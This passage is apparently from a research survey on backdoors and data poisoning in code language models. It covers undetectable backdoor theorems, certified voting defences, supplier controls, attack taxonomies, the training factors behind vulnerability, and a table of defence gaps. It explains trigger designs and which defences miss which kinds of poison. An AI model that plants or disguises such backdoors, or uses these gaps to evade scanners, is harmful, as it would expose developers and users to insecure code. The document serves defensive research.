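### Undetectable backdoors and who can plant them

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a stronger result about a more powerful attacker, the company that trains the model. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For every efficient test A, the difference

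|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

must shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the size of the problem grows.

Their first theorem shows that any classifier can be given a backdoor that a tester without the secret key can't feasibly detect by sending it inputs and reading the answers. The tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, because the trigger works like a digital signature that only the holder of the key can produce. The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption.

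The second theorem holds even if the tester can read the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained by random Fourier features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. A similar construction works for another kind of one-layer network under a different assumption.

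If these theorems extend to models that write code, no scanner that only queries a model can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, although it may still find the ones people actually plant. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, doesn't change it. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger therefore can't count on retraining to remove a backdoor either.

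An attacker who only supplies data can't add a signature checker to the network or choose the random numbers. They have to create the backdoor through samples, which stay in the dataset for a defender to find. In the second theorem, by contrast, the training data is clean, so a data filter would find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing spectral signatures as the reason. This conjecture is doubtful for code, where spectral signatures have missed many poisoned samples. The theorems don't settle whether a data supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor.

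One possible remedy is to make the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, with random numbers it didn't choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the proof doesn't help if the agreed data is poisoned.

Another approach is smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many randomly altered copies of an input. This gives a guarantee without having to detect the attack, but only against triggers that change the input by less than a chosen amount. An attacker who knows that amount can use a larger trigger. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to language models. Triggers based on formatting styles or restructured programs would be hard for it to cover, since they can change text throughout a file.

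### Letting separately trained models vote

A defender can also stop looking for poison and limit how much of the system any one sample can affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this for classifiers:

1. Compute a hash of every training sample, which is a number that depends only on that sample's content. Use it to assign the sample to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same part always gives the same model.
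3. Run every model on a new input and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing a sample changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer stays the same for any

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 101 models vote 71 to 30. The margin is 41, so r is 20. In the worst case, 20 inserted samples flip 20 votes, making the result 51 to 50. A 21st could make it 50 to 51. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part, so the guarantee covers only ten altered samples.

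To cover 250 inserted samples, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, the margin would have to be about 501 votes. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree, and about 1,234 if their votes split in the same proportion as 71 to 30. Sun and colleagues' smaller training set has 21,854 samples, so each of 1,234 models would learn from fewer than 18.

Levine and Feizi's results show the size of this trade-off. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images were both correctly labelled and covered by the guarantee.

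| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
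| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Handwritten digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. On harder images, adding models soon lowers accuracy so much that the guarantee shrinks. Code probably behaves more like the harder images.

Better ways of splitting the training data may not improve the guarantee much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better guarantees by using each sample in several models. But according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both this method and the earlier one, which uses each sample in only one model, come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few samples as possible. Further large improvements are therefore most likely to come from models that need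 less data.

Voting also handles rare idioms poorly. If only 20 files in a corpus use a certain library, at most 20 of 101 models will be trained on it, and the other 81 can outvote them. Khaddaj and colleagues raise this objection to voting in general, because models need many features that only a few samples contain.

The guarantee covers both backdoors and trigger-free poisoning, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the trigger must not already work on models trained without poison. The natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues report would violate this condition. The defender also has to assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples, since an attacker who plants enough of them can win the vote by a wide margin.

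Levine and Feizi got much larger guarantees when the attacker could change only labels. In that setting, every model learns from all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. A company that trusts its own functions but pays outsiders to label them as defective or sound would be in a similar position, though Levine and Feizi didn't test code.

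### From labels to generated code

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why the label guarantee doesn't carry over directly to text. A label is one choice from a short list, while a text is a long series of choices that each depend on the earlier ones. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so it fails if the attacker can alter the third. The large number of possible texts can also split the vote. If 101 models each write a correct function, their names and layouts may all differ, so that no version gets more than one vote.

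Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means that an attacker can't bring about a particular harmful output. If the harmful token has v votes and each other token c has v(c), then m corrupted votes are enough to make it the outright winner when

Σ max(0, v(c) − (v + m − 1)) ≤ m.

The left side is the number of votes the attacker has to take from the other tokens to bring them all below the harmful one. Suppose 101 models split 40, 35 and 26 between three safe options, and none votes for the insecure one. Three corrupted votes can change the winner, but only to another safe option. The attacker must corrupt 26 votes to make the insecure option win. Validity is the more useful guarantee for code, because votes are often split between several good answers.

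For longer texts, the models can vote on each token and continue from the winning one. The guarantee for the whole passage is then the lowest guarantee for any of its tokens. This is slow because every model has to wait for each vote. The models can also write 5 to 20 tokens before each vote, which is faster but splits the votes among more options.

In their main experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model to choose software tools, each on a separate 100 of the 50,000 training samples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 samples to force a different tool call. The copies' combined vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running all 500 copies in parallel would remove the delay but not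 reduce the total amount of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 samples.

Choosing a tool is still close to choosing a label, and the guarantees were much weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker tested free text with 20 models trained on human preferences between answers. Basic voting guaranteed that, on average, about the first six tokens would stay the same with one poisoned sample, and half a token or less with nine. The guarantee against one specific unsafe reply lasted for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned sample, and for eight to nine tokens with nine samples.

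A third guarantee held for at least 21 tokens even with nine poisoned samples, but it applies to many prompts taken together and assumes that the attacker must succeed throughout a conversation. This overstates the protection for code, where a single insecure suggestion can be enough for an attack to succeed.

Voting also helped where the guarantee doesn't apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 models can provably tolerate, and the attack success rate was lower with voting than with a single model in all 24 comparisons. The highest single-model rate, 48.9%, fell to 5.7%. This may be partly because each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned samples. But the attack wasn't designed to defeat voting, so the result is weak evidence of how well voting would work against an attacker who knew about it.

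None of these experiments involved writing code, where two further gaps would matter. The validity guarantee rules out a specific sequence of tokens, but an attacker can write the same vulnerability in many ways, as CodeBreaker showed. The defender would have to list those forms in advance, and so would again need to know the attack's pattern. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could appear in every copy and win the vote.

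### Deciding by source instead of appearance

A developer can also judge a sample by who supplied it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that it is impractical to inspect every sample in the huge datasets deep learning relies on. Checking a limited number of suppliers may be more feasible. None of the experiments described so far measured how much poison supplier checks stop or what they cost, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

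The simplest control is to record a cryptographic hash of every file when the dataset is compiled and reject any file that no longer matches. This reliably catches later tampering and takes little computation, but it can't detect poison that was already in the files. It also rejects legitimate updates, including security fixes, so a frozen dataset may preserve vulnerabilities that the code's maintainers have since fixed.

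Accepting code only from trusted sources covers more attacks, if those sources deserve the trust. GitHub stars are a poor basis for trust because an attacker can inflate them. A short list of carefully checked projects would be safer, but it would leave out most of the public code that makes these models useful.

A limit on files per contributor makes an attacker create or take over more accounts. The table uses an invented corpus in which 9,000 contributors supply five files each and 1,000 supply 200 each. The last column assumes that the attacker wants to plant 250 files.

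| Limit per contributor | Files kept | Share of corpus | Accounts the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 245,000 | 100% | 2 |
| 50 | 95,000 | 39% | 5 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 22% | 25 |

The strictest limit discards more than three quarters of the data but only forces the attacker to use 25 accounts. That is a poor trade if new accounts are free, and a better one if each has to pass an identity check or have a long history.

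An attacker who takes over a trusted account gets past most of these controls. The attacker's files come from an approved source, and their hashes match if the developer recorded them after the break-in. A limit still restricts how many files the attacker can plant. Records of who supplied each file and when let the developer find and remove everything the account contributed after the break-in, though they don't prevent the attack.

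Combining these records with voting would give more protection. Levine and Feizi assign each sample to a part by its content, but their proof also works if the developer assigns all of a contributor's files to the same part. A compromised account can then change only one vote, however many files it holds, and a vote of 71 to 30 withstands any 20 such accounts. After discovering the break-in, the developer needs to retrain only one of the 101 models. The parts would be uneven in size, because some contributors supply far more code than others.

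This version of the guarantee depends on knowing where each file originally came from. Programmers copy one another's code, so a poisoned file from a compromised account can end up in other people's projects and reach several parts of the training data under other names. The developer would have to find the copies and trace them to their source before dividing the data, which gets harder once people have edited them.

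## What a systematic description of poisoning patterns would need

Voting limits the damage from any kind of poison, but filters and scanners work only if the defender knows something about how poison differs from clean data. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to define and systematise the patterns of known attacks. Their own survey and two other reviews begin this work, but the three often put the same attack in different categories.

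### Three classifications that disagree

Yang and colleagues borrow their main division from computer security, where an attack on availability makes a system less usable and an attack on integrity makes it give outputs that the attacker chose. But their survey sorts attacks by whether the trigger is natural, meaning that it already occurs in ordinary code. It therefore classes the attack by Schuster and colleagues as an attack on availability, and one that uses inserted dead code to produce the same insecure suggestion as an attack on integrity. Under the security definitions, both would seem to be attacks on integrity, because both make a model suggest insecure code.

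Chen and colleagues divide attacks by whether the attacker controls only the data or the whole training process, but some of the attacks they review don't fit their definitions. They define a poisoned sample as one that contains a trigger, yet they include an attack by Cotroneo and colleagues that needs no trigger. With less than 3% of the data poisoned in that attack, up to 41% of the code the models wrote was vulnerable. They also list under model poisoning PELICAN, a method that finds exploitable weaknesses in normally trained models, although they note that no attacker planted those weaknesses.

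*A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) describes triggers in more detail, sorting them by six properties: the training stage at which they enter, the parts of the input they occupy, the samples that receive them, how much they vary, whether they change the program's meaning, and how many tokens they contain. It covers targets in much less detail. It classes added statements as changing the program's meaning, but its examples include dead code, which it describes elsewhere as having no effect on the program's behaviour. Ye and colleagues class dead code as preserving meaning.

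The table compares how the three reviews would classify the same cases.

| Case | Yang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure suggestions in ordinary code, with nothing added to the user's input | Availability attack with a natural trigger | Backdoor | Backdoor whose trigger is already in the input |
| An attacker trains a model on poisoned data and publishes it | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |
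| Dead code as a trigger | Preserves the program's function | Not classified by meaning | Changes the program's meaning |

The second row matters most in practice. A defender who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, so they can't use the data filter that the term "data poisoning" may suggest.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Hussain and colleagues point to one paper that counts every wrong answer on altered inputs and another that counts only the answer the attacker wanted. If a model gets 40 of 100 altered inputs wrong, including 10 where it gives the attacker's answer, the attack success rate is 40% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

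*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* describes several attacks on code completion with one scheme, which specifies each attack's trigger and a rule that links part of the trigger to part of the target.

### Six fields for a strict description

Hussain and colleagues define a poisoned sample by how the attacker changes a clean one. If x is the clean input, y its output and t the trigger, the poisoned sample is

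x′ = x if x already contains t, and otherwise x with t added;

y′ = the attacker's version of y.

This covers triggers that already occur in users' code. It could also cover trigger-free poisoning if t were a feature of every ordinary request for a certain kind of code. But then a defender could not infer from the word "trigger" that the input contains anything unusual to look for. A strict description should therefore record separately whether the attack needs a trigger and where the trigger comes from.

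The table lists six fields, each filled in for the example of the prankster who uses an odd variable name to make a model write French greetings.

| Field | What to record | The French-greeting backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker controls samples, labels or the whole training process | Can contribute program files |
| Place of the change | Names, statements, structure, formatting, comments or labels | A variable name and the greeting |
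| Variation | Whether the change is the same everywhere or depends on the program | The same name everywhere |
| Need for a trigger | None, one that the attacker adds, or one already in users' code | The attacker adds it |
| Target | A label, an exact text, or any output with a certain property | Any greeting in French |
| Trace | What a defender can measure, and under what conditions | The name occurs almost only with French greetings |

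The target field matters because a defence that searches for one repeated greeting could miss a backdoor that produces many different French greetings. Similarly, an attacker may want the model to produce one exact vulnerable line or any code with a certain flaw, and these goals leave different traces.

### How training settings change the result

The description should include the conditions under which researchers measure a trace, because the same poison can succeed almost every time or not at all depending on those conditions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART to summarise Java functions. They normally used 10,000 samples, ten epochs and a batch size of one, which means the model updated its weights after every sample.

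The experiments used three kinds of trigger: fixed dead code, dead code that varied according to a grammar, and a comment that a language model wrote separately for each program. The target was always the same false summary. The two measures were the attack success rate and the false trigger rate, which is the share of clean inputs that produce the target.

| What changed | Values compared | Attack success rate |
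|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples in 10,000 (most models and triggers) | 3 → 9 | 0% → above 80% |
| Clean data around 20 poisoned samples (CodeT5, fixed trigger) | 300,000 → 454,451 samples in all | 82.9% → 2.2% |
| Batch size, with 0.1% poisoned (average) | 1 → 32 | Above 80% → below 5% |
| Epochs, with 0.05% poisoned (CodeT5+, fixed trigger) | 4 → 10 | Above 90% → about 25% |
| Tokens added to the basic trigger, with 0.05% poisoned (CodeT5+) | 1–5 → 6–10 | 2.4% → 29.6% |

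When Wang and colleagues used 20 poisoned samples in a dataset of 454,451, the backdoor's highest success rate was 14.1%, and four of the six rates were below 2.5%. The claim they emphasise, that 20 samples are enough to plant a backdoor in a dataset of that size, is therefore true only in a weak sense. The success rate above 80% comes from the smaller dataset of 300,000. PLBART didn't learn the backdoor from 20 poisoned samples at any dataset size between 100,000 and 300,000.

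The results support Souly and colleagues' view that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the percentage. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, no attack on CodeT5 or CodeT5+ worked with one poisoned sample in 10,000, but all three triggers worked with 20 in 200,000. The amount of clean data also matters, because adding 50% more almost eliminated the fixed-trigger backdoor. With so few poisoned samples, chance probably plays a large part too. With the grammatical trigger, the attack's success rate on CodeT5 rose from about 10% at 250,000 samples to 51.8% at 300,000, although the extra clean data should have weakened the backdoor.

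The batch size of one favours the attacker, because each poisoned sample gets its own update. Wang and colleagues suggest larger batches as a precaution, but part of the benefit may come from training the model less. With 10,000 samples, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cuts the updates per epoch from 10,000 to 313. PLBART's BLEU score on clean inputs fell from 18.3 to 2.7, so the model had barely learned to summarise. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost only about two points and stayed above 17, so the precaution looks more promising for them. Developers who trained for longer to compensate might lose some of the protection.

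Adding randomness to the model's choice of words also helped when very little of the data was poisoned. With 0.05% poisoned, it nearly halved the success rate of two triggers on CodeT5. But with 0.5% poisoned, every attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then tried spectral signatures on two datasets, one with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and the other with 20 in 300,000. The filter found none of the poisoned samples in either. But it used only the direction of greatest variation and flagged 12 and 30 samples, 1.5 times the number poisoned. Le and colleagues had found that filters using one to three directions do badly on rare poison, so the failure here is stronger evidence against the usual settings than against the method.

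The study left out four other defences. OSeqL works only on labels, ONION can break code, and activation clustering had done badly in earlier tests. The study excluded CodePurify because it doesn't check comments, which is where the trigger written by a language model was placed. That reason doesn't apply to the two dead-code triggers, but the study didn't test CodePurify on those either.

### Which defences have faced which kinds of poison

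The next table shows how five defences perform against kinds of poison that could weaken the trace each defence relies on. "Good" means that the defence detected or stopped most of the poison. "Mixed" means that the result depended heavily on the settings or the attack, and "partly" means that tests covered only some attacks of that kind. "Untested" means that no study described so far reports a test.

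| Defence | Trace it needs | Same trigger everywhere | Trigger varies by program | Trigger is the way the code is written | No trigger | Hidden or disguised insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | A common shift in representations | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| KillBadCode | Repeated unnatural tokens | Good | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| EliBadCode | A name that forces one label | Good | Good | Untested | Untested | Doesn't apply |
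| DeCE | A target that stays improbable in training | Good | Good | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| CodeScan | Insecure code with a consistent structure | Good | Partly | Untested | Good | Mixed |

The table omits static analysers and language-model reviewers because they rely on recognising the insecure code, not the trigger. CodeBreaker tested its disguises against both.

Nine of the 25 cells are untested, and four of those are in the column for triggers that consist of how the code is written. The traces suggest that KillBadCode and EliBadCode would probably do badly on these triggers, because they look for tokens or names. DeCE and CodeScan look at the target, so a change in the form of the trigger should affect them less. Testing DeCE on the attacks of Ye and colleagues would be a good first experiment, because DeCE needs no clean reference data and has already worked on models of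 a similar size.

DeCE's chances against trigger-free poisoning look worse, because insecure code in an ordinary context may not be improbable. Honest programmers write it too.

A fuller table would also separate attacks by poisoning rate. The published tests of KillBadCode, DeCE and CodeScan all used rates above 0.1%, whereas Wang and colleagues planted working backdoors at rates below 0.01%.

### What researchers can share

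To fill the empty cells, researchers need to test different defences on the same poisoned datasets and models, but at present they often have to make their own. Chen and colleagues maintain an online list of open-source tools and datasets, Ye and colleagues have published their source code, and Wang and colleagues offer their code and full results. Others can use these to recreate poisoned models, but small differences in training can change the outcome, as the experiments on batch size show.

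Yan and colleagues plan to release the 90 poisoned and 27 clean models from the main CodeScan experiment. These would be most useful to people who design scanners for code generation. They cover only Python and three vulnerabilities, with no rare poison. They also include no defect detectors or other classifiers, which EliBadCode needs.

A public collection needs enough clean models to measure false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models on average has about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 27 in Yan and colleagues' collection. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 59 clean models, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

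A basic collection of small models would not take very much computing time. Training five models for each combination of five kinds of poison and three amounts would produce 75 poisoned models, and 59 clean ones would bring the total to 134. Le and colleagues needed five processor hours per experiment, and at that rate training all 134 would take about 670 processor hours. Models with billions of parameters would take much longer.

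### Defences that fit the past

The main objection to a catalogue of attacks is that defenders would build their tools to fit it. A new attack could then get past all of them, and good scores on the catalogue would make defenders overconfident. For example, Ye and colleagues describe earlier triggers for code as mostly changed names or dead code, and the detection methods they tested found far fewer triggers that restructured the program.

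But the catalogue by Yang and colleagues already had a category for such triggers in 2024. Other researchers had used meaning-preserving code changes as watermarks, so that programmers could tell if someone trained a model on their work without permission. The catalogue lists this under "poisoning for good". A defender who classified methods by how they change the data, rather than by their purpose, could have tested filters on these watermarks before Ye and colleagues published their attack.

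Hussain and colleagues also used their taxonomy to predict an attack. Three of them had earlier found that code models cope well when random statements are missing from their training data, so the group suggested that a backdoor might survive if some samples contained only part of the trigger. They didn't test this. Ye and colleagues later found a similar effect in trained models, where part of a combined trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor.

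A catalogue can therefore point to untried attacks, but only along the dimensions it includes, so a new kind of trigger could fall outside it. A better basis for defences is what an attack must leave behind to work, regardless of its form.

### Traces that an attack cannot avoid

A backdoor needs some feature that predicts the target. Suppose that n poisoned samples pair a feature with the target, and m clean samples have the same feature with other outputs. The share of samples with the feature that point to the target is

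n/(n + m).

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 clean samples and 100 poisoned ones. If a feature appears in every poisoned sample and in 20 clean ones, it occurs with the attacker's target 83% of the time. If it appears in 61% of the clean samples instead, that falls to 0.16%. Real models combine many features, so this isn't an exact threshold for success, but it explains why Sun and colleagues' common token made a poor trigger and why Ye and colleagues' patterns worked less well when they were already widespread.

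Wang and colleagues found the same tendency among 96 trigger tokens that each occurred in between 0.1% and 1% of samples. Rarer tokens gave higher success rates, with correlations of −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. Rarity accounted for only 16% of the variation in success rates at most, and the result for CodeT5+ could easily have been chance.

This feature can be a repeated token, which is what KillBadCode looks for, but it doesn't have to be. The program-specific triggers of Yang, Xu and colleagues worked without a shared token. So did the comments in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which had almost no words in common but succeeded more than 80% of the time on two models with 0.1% of the data poisoned. These comments all contained code, and the models may have learned to respond to that. If so, counting kinds of comment would expose the backdoor where counting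 tokens would not, and deleting all comments before training would prevent it.

Models poisoned with varying triggers also tend to give the attacker's output for clean code. With 10% of the data poisoned and a comment of this kind as the trigger, CodeT5 gave the attacker's summary for up to 1.2% of clean functions. In a test set of 10,000 functions, that would be up to 120 identical and mostly wrong summaries, which a developer could notice without knowing the trigger. At poisoning rates below 1%, CodeT5 did this for under 0.2% of clean functions, or fewer than 20 in the same test set, so the poisoning would be harder to notice this way.

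Target consistency, which CodeScan uses, is harder to avoid. An attacker who wants one particular line of code has to teach the model that line. If any insecure code will do, the attacker can spread the poisoned samples over several versions, but each version then has fewer samples. In Yan and colleagues' test with three versions, the one that CodeScan missed rarely appeared in the model's suggestions.

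This doesn't prove that consistency is necessary. The harm to users depends on how often they receive any insecure suggestion, whether or not it is the same one each time. A model that uses many versions of an insecure suggestion, each of them rarely, could still be dangerous, and nobody has tested CodeScan on more than three versions. An attacker who wants the model to write insecure code can't remove that code as a trace of the attack, but a scanner has to recognise it in every form.

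CodeScan also relies on the poisoned model completing the target from its first token when the trigger is absent. Attacks don't obviously depend on this behaviour. It seems to be a side effect of learning from poisoned samples, and it was incomplete in two of the TrojanPuzzle models. A defence that relies on a side effect may work for years, but its designers should expect attackers to try to remove that effect.

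A defender can't identify an attacker even from an unavoidable trace, because clean data can contain equally strong links between a rare feature and an output. The defender can still use the trace to decide which samples to examine or leave out.

### Publishing a list of weaknesses

Attackers could also use the table of defences, looking at "poor" results to see which kind of poison a defence misses and at untested cells for ideas about where to experiment. But much of this information is already public in papers that come with working code. Leaving it out of the table would inconvenience attackers slightly, but developers who don't read every paper might then trust a defence in a situation that its designers never tested.

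A sensible compromise is to publish the kind of poison, the trace and the measured result, but restrict access to the poisoned samples and the code that makes them. Yan and colleagues are putting their attacked models through an internal review before release. Researchers who find a new weakness in a defence can tell its designers first and agree on a publication date. The delay gives the designers time to fix or withdraw the defence, but it shouldn't be indefinite, because an attacker may find the same weakness independently.
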